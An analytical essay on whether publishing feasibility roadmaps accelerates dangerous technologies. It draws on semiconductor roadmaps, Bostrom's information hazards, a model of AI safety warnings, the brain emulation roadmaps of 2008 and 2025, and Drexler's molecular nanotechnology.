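# Can Publishing Feasibility Roadmaps for Dangerous Technologies Speed Up Their Development?

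## What a feasibility roadmap is and how it could speed a technology up

A feasibility roadmap is an assessment of whether people could build a technology and what steps, obstacles and resources would be involved. It often leaves aside whether anyone should build it. Most roadmaps cover technologies such as computer chips or hydrogen fuel and are uncontroversial. Roadmaps for technologies that could do great harm are more contentious, because a careful account of how to build something may help someone build it sooner. Scientists and officials have debated versions of this concern over the atomic bomb, cryptography, altered influenza viruses and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

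The term "roadmap" comes from corporate planning. *Creativity Support for Roadmapping* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2007) traces the practice to Motorola and Corning in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and reduces every roadmap to three questions: where are we now, where do we want to go, and how can we get there? *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is more specific. It describes a roadmap as a document that lists performance targets, the technologies that might meet them, and milestones. It treats the roadmap as high-level strategy only, so anyone who wants to act on it still has to write a detailed project plan.

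That separates a roadmap from a blueprint, which has enough detail for a competent team to start building. A roadmap also differs from a discovery paper, in which researchers report something they have already done, and from a risk warning, in which authors describe the harm a technology would cause and may not discuss how to make it. Real documents mix these types. An author who wants readers to take a danger seriously usually has to show that it is possible, so a persuasive warning tends to include a roadmap. The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software) is one of the purest examples of a roadmap.

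### Why industries write roadmaps

Chipmakers' reasons for publishing roadmaps are the best documented. A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many firms at roughly the same time, and no supplier wants to spend years on a machine its customers turn out not to need.

In April 1991 nearly 100 people from American companies, universities and government met in North Carolina to decide whether the industry could develop a 0.12-micron manufacturing process ahead of current forecasts. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the meeting from inside SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium. The participants also had to identify the most critical work and when it would need funding to meet the goal by 2000. They produced a plan for gaining about one chip generation by that year. People in the industry generally thought they could go faster,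 but even for memory chips, that left open whether doing so was economically worthwhile.

Later roadmaps were bigger. About 200 people worked on the 1992 edition, which looked 15 years ahead, and the Semiconductor Industry Association distributed the results worldwide for free. The US government used the roadmap to help set its research priorities, SEMATECH adopted it as a strategic plan, and other organisations used it to rank their investments.

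SEMATECH then adopted a strategy to cut the gap between chip generations from three years to two, according to Flamm (2009), *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three-year steps, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year ahead of its forecast, and the 1997 edition switched to two-year steps. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm reports a common belief in the industry that close coordination had sped innovation up, but also says that intensifying global competition gave firms their own reasons to hurry. The industry also beat the date in its own roadmap, so it can't simply have been following the document. The joint effort behind the roadmap probably mattered more than the printed schedule.

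A forecast can also help make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, he said, "In one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy." Companies knew they had to keep up with the predicted pace to compete, so they spent what it took. Moore added that the forecast was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese chip industry. Japanese firms planned from the top down and had struggled because the industry seemed to move at random. Once they had a road map, they became formidable competitors.

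Intel still had a motive to spread the forecast, because it could meet it only if other companies developed the materials and equipment. According to the business history *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates set up the roadmaps to steer the direction and pace of the whole field.

The claim that Moore's law was self-fulfilling has two weaknesses. Moore told Fortune (2002) that the law did not drive Intel in the beginning, and that the company had really pushed the pace only over the last few generations of technology. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, points out that the law looks accurate largely because people kept changing it. Moore's yearly doubling became a doubling every two years in 1975, and popular writers later settled on 18 months. A target that moves with the industry can't have been driving it the whole time. The chip case does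 support the more modest claim that a shared forecast can coordinate companies that already have money, skilled staff and a reason to build. It is much less clear whether a few outsiders can start something from nothing by publishing a forecast.

### Information hazards

Most of the vocabulary for the dangerous cases comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the design of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Merely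 showing that something is possible can also raise an imitator's odds of success.

An *attention hazard* is the risk created by drawing attention to information that is already public. Somebody who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and an expert discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search for a good one. Bostrom therefore rejects the common defence that an idea already in print can do no further harm.

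Suppressing an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide it may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into pursuing it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Feasibility roadmaps mostly carry idea and attention hazards. A sensible author can leave out the dangerous data, but leaving out the idea is harder because it is the subject of the document. A hazard is only a risk, however. According to an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can count as an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Bostrom does not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. People can use his typology as a checklist,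 but they still have to assess each case.

### How a roadmap could bring a technology closer

The *recruiting effect* is a roadmap's influence on people who are choosing what to do with their careers. A young scientist who suspects that a problem is hopeless will avoid it. A roadmap can change that judgement, and by breaking the problem into parts, it can help a chemist or programmer find one that suits them. Bostrom observes that serious academics may also avoid topics that attract crackpots, for fear of looking flaky. A sober technical report from a respectable institution could remove some of that stigma. Industry deliberately uses roadmaps to recruit. For example, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (2025) included workforce strategies in its latest chip roadmap.

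The *funding effect* works on governments, foundations and investors. Garcia and Bray recommend roadmaps partly as a marketing tool. They also describe a type of roadmap that follows a single emerging technology, which they say may lead to a decision to give that technology more resources. Spencer and Seidel report that a series of reports advising the US president on the chip industry brought in extra research money, mainly from the Department of Defense.

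In sociologists' general account, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on corporate visions of artificial general intelligence, explains this mechanism. People who understand it have a reason to exaggerate, and *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) attributes a good deal of hype to this incentive. A roadmap can therefore attract money even when it is wrong. Bostrom's definition does not cover this possibility because it is limited to true information.

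The *rivalry effect* needs no technical content at all. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and has to decide whether to warn the public. A competitor who sees the warning learns that the hazard is real, which makes rushing ahead look more costly. The competitor also infers that the laboratory is probably well advanced, since dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, and this makes catching up look more valuable. In the model, speeding up pays once the competitor's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is advanced reaches

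u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

Here v_H is the value to the competitor of speeding up if the laboratory is advanced, v_L is the value if it is not, c is the ordinary cost of speeding up, and h is the extra loss from risk once the hazard is confirmed. With the invented values v_H = 10, v_L = 2, c = 4 and h = 2, the threshold is one half. The threshold rises as the hazard gets worse and falls as speeding up becomes more valuable.

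This argument is theoretical, and the warning in it confirms only the hazard, whereas a roadmap would usually give a rival more information. Ding also gives one suggestive real example. OpenAI reported that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

*Technical guidance* is the most direct way a roadmap can speed a technology up. A team with a good roadmap can skip dead ends and start early on the parts that take longest. The chip roadmaps were meant to help in this way, by identifying likely "showstoppers" in time for firms to work on them. Moore's remark about Japan suggests that such guidance may help followers more than leaders, who already have a fair idea of the route.

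But guidance can be bad. At one of SEMATECH's workshops in 1987 and 1988, specialists in lithography (the printing of circuit patterns with light) listed X-rays among the options for 0.35-micron chips. They did not develop the idea of extending the existing ultraviolet method to chips that small, and the industry did not decide to extend it until 1994. Spencer and Seidel say that roadmaps are out of date as soon as they are written.

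### How a roadmap could make things safer

A published roadmap also reaches defenders, who can patch software, develop vaccines or tighten controls on materials. Much of this work takes years, so an early start helps. Bostrom grants that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge.

Ding's model supports a more precise argument for giving warnings. Suppose the laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It will then give a warning only when the protection outweighs the added danger from its rival, and voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident even though some rivals speed up. This result may not hold if the laboratory also gets an outside reward. It may therefore not apply to research papers, because academics get citations, grants and jobs for publishing.

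An early roadmap could also lead to restraint. Governments and scientists find it easier to agree not to build something before anyone has committed laboratories, budgets and careers to it. Bostrom argues that even a country with overwhelming conventional superiority might lose by rushing to invent a fission bomb, since its rivals would eventually get one too.

Finally, a roadmap can discourage people from pursuing a technology. A reader who hoped for a quick result may learn that the task needs decades of work and instruments that nobody has. News of a competitor's progress can also discourage people. In a variation on Ding's model where the leader is too far ahead to catch, evidence of the lead reduces the rival's investment. Discouragement can improve safety by slowing development, but it can also harm safety, because the readers who give up could include people who would have worked on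 defences.

### Earlier than what?

Acceleration means how much earlier a technology arrives than it would have without the publication. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived otherwise, and experts disagree about this even for chips, which have decades of data. According to the trade magazine Bits&Chips, Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the steady pace of progress to the ordinary learning curve, in which manufacturers get better at making a product as they gain experience with it. If Rhines is right, chips would have improved at much the same rate without Moore's forecast.

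The closest thing to an experiment came when the international chip roadmap ended in 2015. Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues (2024) write in *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* that years of "disjointed efforts" followed. But they were introducing a successor roadmap, which may have given them a reason to criticize the years without one, and disjointed work isn't necessarily slow.

The effect of publishing a roadmap for a dangerous technology depends a lot on how soon somebody else would have published an equivalent one. If another group was two years away from doing so, withholding the roadmap delays the technology by roughly two years at most, unless publishing early sets off a race that would otherwise never have begun.

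A calculation with invented numbers shows how a roadmap's effects on development of the technology and on defences might be compared. Suppose publishing the roadmap creates a 20% chance that some reader starts a programme three years earlier, and its guidance saves that programme one further year. The expected acceleration of the technology is 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8 years. If there is also a 50% chance that work on defences starts two years earlier, the expected acceleration of defences is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 years, which is 0.2 years more.

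The average hides a wide spread. If the two chances are independent of each other, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Technology earlier by | Defence earlier by | Change in defenders' margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side reacts | 40% | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| Only defenders react | 40% | 0 years | 2 years | +2 years |
| Only a builder reacts | 10% | 4 years | 0 years | −4 years |
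| Both react | 10% | 4 years | 2 years | −2 years |

The defenders therefore lose two or four years one time in five. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes might turn down this bet even though it looks good on average. If the chance of inspiring a builder is 25% instead of 20%, the expected gains and losses cancel out exactly, and probably no one can estimate that chance to within five percentage points.

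The sum counts a year of defence as equal to a year of acceleration, which is wrong if there is no defence to find, or if one early year is enough to produce a vaccine. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a programme that starts three years early may spend those years waiting for better instruments. It leaves out who builds the technology, how much harm it would do, any good it might do, and how rivals would react once the first programme became known. It also leaves out restraint and discouragement.

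With so much missing, the history of what readers actually did is a better guide than arithmetic. Four questions are worth asking about any published roadmap:

1. Who read it? Sales and citations give a rough idea, but one reader with a budget can matter more than ten thousand without.
2. What did those readers then do? The strongest evidence is a programme, a grant or a change of career that the people involved traced to the document at the time.
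3. Would they have done it anyway? Similar work already under way elsewhere suggests that they would.
4. What did defenders gain, and did they get it early enough to use?

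## The brain emulation roadmaps of 2008 and 2025

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to trace its cells and their connections, and turn the scan into a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal processes as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this differs from imitating behaviour alone, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

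The 2025 report succeeds a roadmap that two Oxford researchers published in 2008. Both documents deliberately leave out ethics. The 17 years between them are long enough to look for effects of publishing the first.

### Why emulation might be dangerous

If people could copy a skilled worker's mind like a file, an employer could run as many copies as it had computers for. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote that the economic impact "could be immense", which made emulation worth studying even if the chance of achieving it was small.

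The copies might also suffer. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg said that emulations might have rights and still "have existences not worth experiencing". Other people could edit, delete or pirate them. Emulated animals raise a similar problem, and *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals.

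The most relevant worry for a roadmap is that emulation research could partly succeed. A team that worked out how some brain circuits learn could help AI developers long before it could copy a person. The result would be *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. It might be powerful without having human values or being easy to understand. Nick Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted human-like mind. According to Eth (2017), Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch.

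Bostrom discusses the question at more length in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, lists three supposed advantages of emulations over other AI: people better understand how emulations would perform, emulations would inherit human values, and they would take over more slowly. Bostrom doubts all three. Modified emulations would be hard to predict, and a copy accurate enough to do a job might not keep the original's values. A second upheaval could also follow when emulations or humans built a more advanced AI. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first upheaval, but that its effect on the combined risk from both is unclear. Promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humans can learn to control AI, and less for people who worry about neuromorphic AI.

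One of the 2008 roadmap's two authors came to doubt whether people should promote brain emulation, but the other, Sandberg, was more favourable. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. If the first emulation needs a whole supercomputer, nobody can run a million of them soon afterwards. On their view, a roadmap that speeds up emulation could make the world safer. They also tentatively recommend open research and open-source software, as long as people can keep computers secure, but think openness may be more dangerous if computing time is easy to steal.

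*Superintelligence* left the question open, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the research. Its author thinks complete success would be very valuable, because a copied person could help protect humanity from dangerous AI. But the essay argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly help AI developers, and that most research programmes that make progress will end up in that range. It also argues that keeping the work secret would be difficult, because methods spread when staff change jobs. The author, who is not a neuroscientist, says few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have managed to emulate.

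Sandberg and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, were less worried. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research may not help AI much, because the research doesn't have to depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. That follows from the 2008 roadmap's hypothesis that a team could copy a brain using a complete list of its parts and the rules each part follows, without knowing why the whole thing works.

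The 2025 report weakens this reassurance. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record every cell in a large brain in the foreseeable future. They recommend studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying those rules to mammals. Such rules would be closer to something an AI developer could use than a plain copy of a brain would be, though they still wouldn't amount to a theory of intelligence.

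### The 2008 roadmap

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom list 13 participants, including Koene, the brain-scanning specialist Kenneth Hayworth, the economist Robin Hanson and two nanotechnology researchers, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas. The group chose not to discuss social and economic effects, theories of mind, personal identity or ethics. Sandberg and Bostrom explained that those discussions would benefit from a better understanding of the brain and would probably be the subject of future workshops. Sandberg's papers on the ethics and dangers of emulation came out six years after the roadmap.

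Most of the roadmap is about what a team would need. First, the team would have to preserve, stain and scan a brain. Software would then clean up the images, trace each cell, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimate how each part behaves. The resulting model would need a simulated body and surroundings with things to see, hear and touch. Estimates of the computing power required ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, depending on how much biological detail turns out to matter.

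Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a purely theoretical technology attracts untestable claims, so they adopted a rule that the computer scientist Nick Szabo called "falsifiable design". Anyone proposing such a technology should list the untested assumptions and design experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Szabo thought nobody should rely on a proposal for an important decision without these. Following the rule makes a roadmap more honest, and also more useful to anyone trying to build the technology, since a list of key experiments is most of a research plan.

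Sandberg and Bostrom also asked whether such a speculative study was premature. They answered that when the stakes may be extremely high, people should use the best methods available, even weak ones, and that the alternative was to "turn a blind eye". This is a good reason to study feasibility, but a weak one for publishing the answer without discussing whether anyone should act on it. A feasibility study can also include the case against building the technology, as the 2024 report on mirror bacteria did. Sandberg and Bostrom also had some hope of drawing people into the field, since one of their reasons for taking an interest in emulation was that it might be "a strong vision to stimulate computational neuroscience".

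The document had a large gap as technical guidance. Koene told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that the participants largely agreed it was not really a roadmap, because it contained no concrete plan. It concentrated on mapping the brain's structure and did not properly address how to work out what each piece does from its input and output signals. Koene was still trying to fill this gap in *Where We Go From Here* (2019), through a series of events that the Carboncopies Foundation had started in order to update the roadmap.

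### The 2025 report

The new report is more openly promotional. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is for "researchers, funders, and technical professionals", and they hope to attract new talent. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related work. They do not examine ethics, social effects, consciousness or whether a copy would keep someone's personality. The Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute paid for the work. Foresight also supports the field with fellowships, prizes and grants, according to the talk *Neurons to Networks* (niamh, 2024).

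The report covers worms, fruit flies, young zebrafish, mice and humans. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the worm and the fly. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Recording activity is harder. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish individual cells and signals. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch single signals.

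The 2025 report recommends collecting very detailed data on small animals while developing cheaper scanning and better computing for mammals. It argues that a validated emulation of a small animal would help justify the large investments needed for mammals, so the early experiments are partly a way to raise money. It also calls for new kinds of organisation, including specialised start-ups and "focused research organisations", which are set up to build one scientific tool or dataset. Both would need reliable long-term funding. The report discloses that one of its five authors, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems, a brain emulation start-up.

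### Who joined the field

The field still had fewer than 500 people after 17 years, which suggests that the 2008 roadmap drew few people into it. But that number is a rough estimate, and there is no matching figure for 2008, so the field could have grown a lot from almost nothing.

The people who are easiest to trace were mostly involved already. Koene had been working on these problems since 1994. Hayworth came to the workshop as an invited expert, and by 2014 he had helped create a brain-scanning system at Harvard. From 2010 to 2012 Koene was director of analysis at Halcyon Molecular. The Org's profile of its founder, Michael Andregg, describes the company as an attempt to make DNA sequencing cheaper with electron microscopes. Andregg started another company, Eon Systems, in 2024. It lists as advisers Sandberg and a George Mason University economist formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute,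 evidently Robin Hanson. The 2025 report thanks Andregg and Sandberg for their help.

These people seem to be a small group who have kept in touch for nearly two decades, and the workshop and the roadmap may have helped them do so. But their connections don't show that anyone changed careers because of the roadmap. The 2025 report cannot have inspired Eon, which began before it came out.

Max Schons, joint first author of the 2025 report, recalls in *Building Brains on a Computer* first hearing people seriously discuss running a brain on a computer in 2023. That was 15 years after the 2008 roadmap came out, and is evidence of how little the roadmap had spread. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, describes building a digital brain as a research goal in a McGovern Institute profile. But Deng helped with the 2025 report and so, like Schons, was involved before it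 appeared.

The 2008 roadmap had a clearer effect on how researchers measure progress. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested counting an emulation as a success if it differed from the original by less than the brain's own random variation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this approach underlies ZAPBench, a test in which models use 10 seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity to predict the next 30 seconds, across more than 70,000 neurons. A shared test can speed up a field by making it obvious which methods work.

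### Who paid for cheaper brain maps

The best evidence of rapid progress is the fall in the cost of mapping a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for inflation, it fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. This 165-fold drop did not all happen after the 2008 roadmap, since the worm map dates from 1986. Its makers traced all 300 or so neurons by hand. The two figures also come from different animals. For a typical large neuron in the mouse cortex, just correcting the computer's tracing of the nearby branches takes a person about 40 hours and costs around $400.

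Zanichelli and colleagues credit faster electron microscopes and AI software for the savings. Neither depended on anyone wanting to copy people into computers. Google researchers developed one of the main AI tracing methods. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the project that mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, hoping to improve machine learning. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) lists other programmes that were already under way, including the US BRAIN project, the European Union's Human Brain Project and university laboratories at Harvard and MIT.

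There is no good evidence that these funders acted because of the 2008 roadmap, and they had many other reasons to fund the work. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves pointed out that a complete parts list of the brain would be very useful for ordinary research. Koene has called emulation a "natural outcome" of successful neuroscience. If he is right, most of the mapping would have happened without the roadmap.

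Eon is the clearest example of money going to emulation itself. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, explained the timing by arguing that AI could take over checking brain maps and cut costs a thousandfold, which would make Eon's plan feasible for the first time. That explanation did not depend on a roadmap. In the same announcement, Untapped made the serious mistake of referring to a recently completed map of a mouse brain with about 75 million neurons, when researchers had mapped only a tiny part of one.

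In March 2026 Eon connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. The company describes it as the first complete brain emulation to show several behaviours (Nemitz, *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, 2026). The model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and it can walk and groom itself. It can't form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections with experience (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). The result is impressive given that Eon used a brain map made by other people, but the model is still a long way from an emulation that could learn a job, let alone replace a human worker.

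Much more money has gone to a neighbouring goal, building AI inspired by the brain. Flourish, a start-up with this goal, raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth came from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) traces the company to Thomas Reardon, who had led work on a neural wristband at Meta. The company says it wants to make AI use less energy, and its public case for investment doesn't depend on copying a whole brain. The Effective Altruism Forum essay quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". That is close to the outcome Bostrom feared, but the push for it came from investors who wanted cheaper AI.

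Stanford announced another large project in November 2026, a "digital twin" of the human brain. Its scientists plan to train a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is useful or feasible. Both projects came after the 2025 report, but so did much other investment in AI and neuroscience, so the timing is weak evidence that the report led to them.

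### How much difference could money make?

Sandberg's 2014 model is a way to estimate how far funding could bring emulation forward. It treats emulation as possible once three things exist: enough computing power, a way to scan a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. In symbols,

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

so the last one to arrive sets the date. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with different guesses for each. Scanning research starts at a random point within 30 years and usually takes about a decade. Neuroscience starts at the same time but can take much longer. Hardware is ready when computing power per dollar, multiplied by the project's budget, reaches what the emulation needs. The budget ranges from $1 million to $1 billion.

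Among scenarios where emulation eventually arrived, half did so before 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040. But the results depend heavily on how computing improves:

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress levels off, newer data | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Progress levels off, older data | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
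| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

Finding out how much detail an emulation needs could change the expected date more than any likely increase in the computing budget. Multiplying the budget by a thousand has the same effect as about ten doublings in computing power per dollar. If each doubling takes two years, a billion-dollar project could afford its computer 20 years before a million-dollar one. The lowest and highest computing estimates in the 2008 roadmap differ by about 50 doublings, or 100 years at the same pace.

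A roadmap might matter more by getting research started early. Suppose one persuades a funder to begin serious scanning work ten years sooner, and the neuroscience starts sooner too. In the first version of the model, this helps only in the 43% of scenarios where scanning or neuroscience comes last, and by at most ten years in each. The average acceleration is therefore at most 0.43 × 10 = 4.3 years. With the older computing data, the limit is 6.8 years. With steady exponential growth, it is close to zero, because emulation would still have to wait for computers.

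These numbers are weak evidence. Sandberg describes the model as mostly combining the author's own guesses. It does not include a budget for scanning or neuroscience, the areas where a roadmap would be most likely to raise money, or the possibility that AI does the research.

Computing looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2014. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the largest AI computer clusters could run a simplified model of a human brain, though not one that could form lasting memories. They consider missing data a more fundamental limit. If they are right, money for scanning and experiments could now bring the date forward by more than the original model suggests.

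That would also weaken the safety argument for moving quickly. Eckersley and Sandberg wanted emulation to arrive while computers were still slow. In Sandberg's model, the most sudden changes happen when the neuroscience is the last part to be completed, because by then there may be enough computing power to run huge numbers of copies at once. Current cost estimates are more reassuring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of running one human emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which would keep the first ones rare.

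The same post gives the mid-2040s as the earliest expert estimate for emulating a human brain, usually for only a few seconds, unless AI that matches humans in all areas arrives first. In that case, according to the post, emulation would follow within several years, since scanning a brain and running animal tests would still take time. The post also reports that AI is already removing the need for people to check brain maps by hand, which leaves physical scanning as the likely bottleneck. A roadmap published now could help researchers plan that work, but AI would probably have far more effect than the roadmap on when they finish.

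## Molecular nanotechnology: a detailed vision that its funders set aside

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing things by joining molecules one at a time in chosen places. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described it in a bestselling book in 1986 and in a technical one in 1992. Histories of dangerous technologies mostly cover the ones that somebody built, which can make publishing a roadmap look more effective than it is. Drexler's proposal is a useful check on this bias because it had a detailed design, a famous warning and many readers, but nobody has built the machinery he described in the 40 years since.

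### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny devices that would guide chemical reactions by bringing reactive molecules together at the right spot and angle. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so this control should prevent most unwanted reactions.

*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a factory that could fit on a desk. Its smallest machines would join molecules into parts, conveyors would carry the parts to larger machines, and the process would repeat until the product was big enough to pick up. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by an American grant-maker, lists Drexler's targets. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under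 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). Production systems could double in the same time. At that rate, one factory could become about 400 in a day, given enough materials and energy.

Drexler warned in the first book, in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". In the best-known scenario, "grey goo", tiny machines outcompete living things and use up the planet's resources by copying themselves. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that this could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design such machines on purpose. Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology now think cheap, mass-produced weapons are the more likely danger.

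Drexler thought the technology was inevitable and therefore wanted the United States and its allies to research it vigorously. In an unusually open appeal to the rivalry effect, Drexler wrote in 2003 that failing to develop it in a competitive world "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. It coordinates federal agencies and does not award grants itself. The agencies spent about $464 million on nanotechnology in the 2001 budget year, the initiative's first, up from about $270 million the year before. By 2015 the annual budget was more than $1.5 billion.

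Drexler's vision played some part in this, and the best evidence comes from one of his opponents, Richard Smalley. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) and became a leading campaigner for a national nanotechnology programme. In an exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 "was the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". Smalley was trying to be polite at that point in the letter, but the remark is still unusually direct evidence that the book drew someone into the field.

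The initiative also had other origins. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), federal agencies began informal talks in the mid-1990s, as researchers they were already funding found better ways to measure and manipulate very small structures. A 1999 workshop then guided the initiative's first plan, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Research Directions II*. The agencies would probably have started something similar without Drexler.

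The funders didn't adopt Drexler's design. A planning chapter published by the Clinton White House covers the synthesis of "nanostructures" from organic, inorganic and biological materials. Its contributors expected chemists to gain increasing precision, but through better processing and assembly of materials. The initiative's official definition of nanotechnology covers almost any control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, so a carbon nanotube qualifies just as a molecular factory would. Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science of this kind. Zyvex Labs' *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2017) dates the first American funding offered explicitly for Drexler's goal to December 2016. Zyvex, a Texas company, hoped to receive some of that money and had already won government research contracts for related work.

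Politicians may have thought they were funding molecular manufacturing. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine that took Drexler's side, argued that lawmakers had this in mind when they discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, rather than products like stain-free trousers. If so, Drexler's vision helped attract funding, but mostly for other people's research. However, the agencies' own plans are better evidence of what they meant to fund than a claim about what politicians were thinking.

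### The argument with Smalley

In Scientific American in 2001, Smalley argued against assemblers. He said that an assembler would need several "fingers" to hold all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in an open letter that no proposal used such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery) position molecules without them, he argued, and an assembler could too.

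Smalley then asked what would replace the fingers. He argued that something like an enzyme would need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes and no liquid. Machines would press suitable molecules together in a vacuum, and engineers would choose the reactions that worked reliably. Smalley agreed that pressing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He predicted that the list of reliable reactions would be very short.

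This was their real disagreement, and neither could settle it in 2003 because nobody had done the experiments. Drexler was relying on calculations and Smalley on his experience as a chemist. None of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed about a decade later suggested that the exchange had been conclusive.

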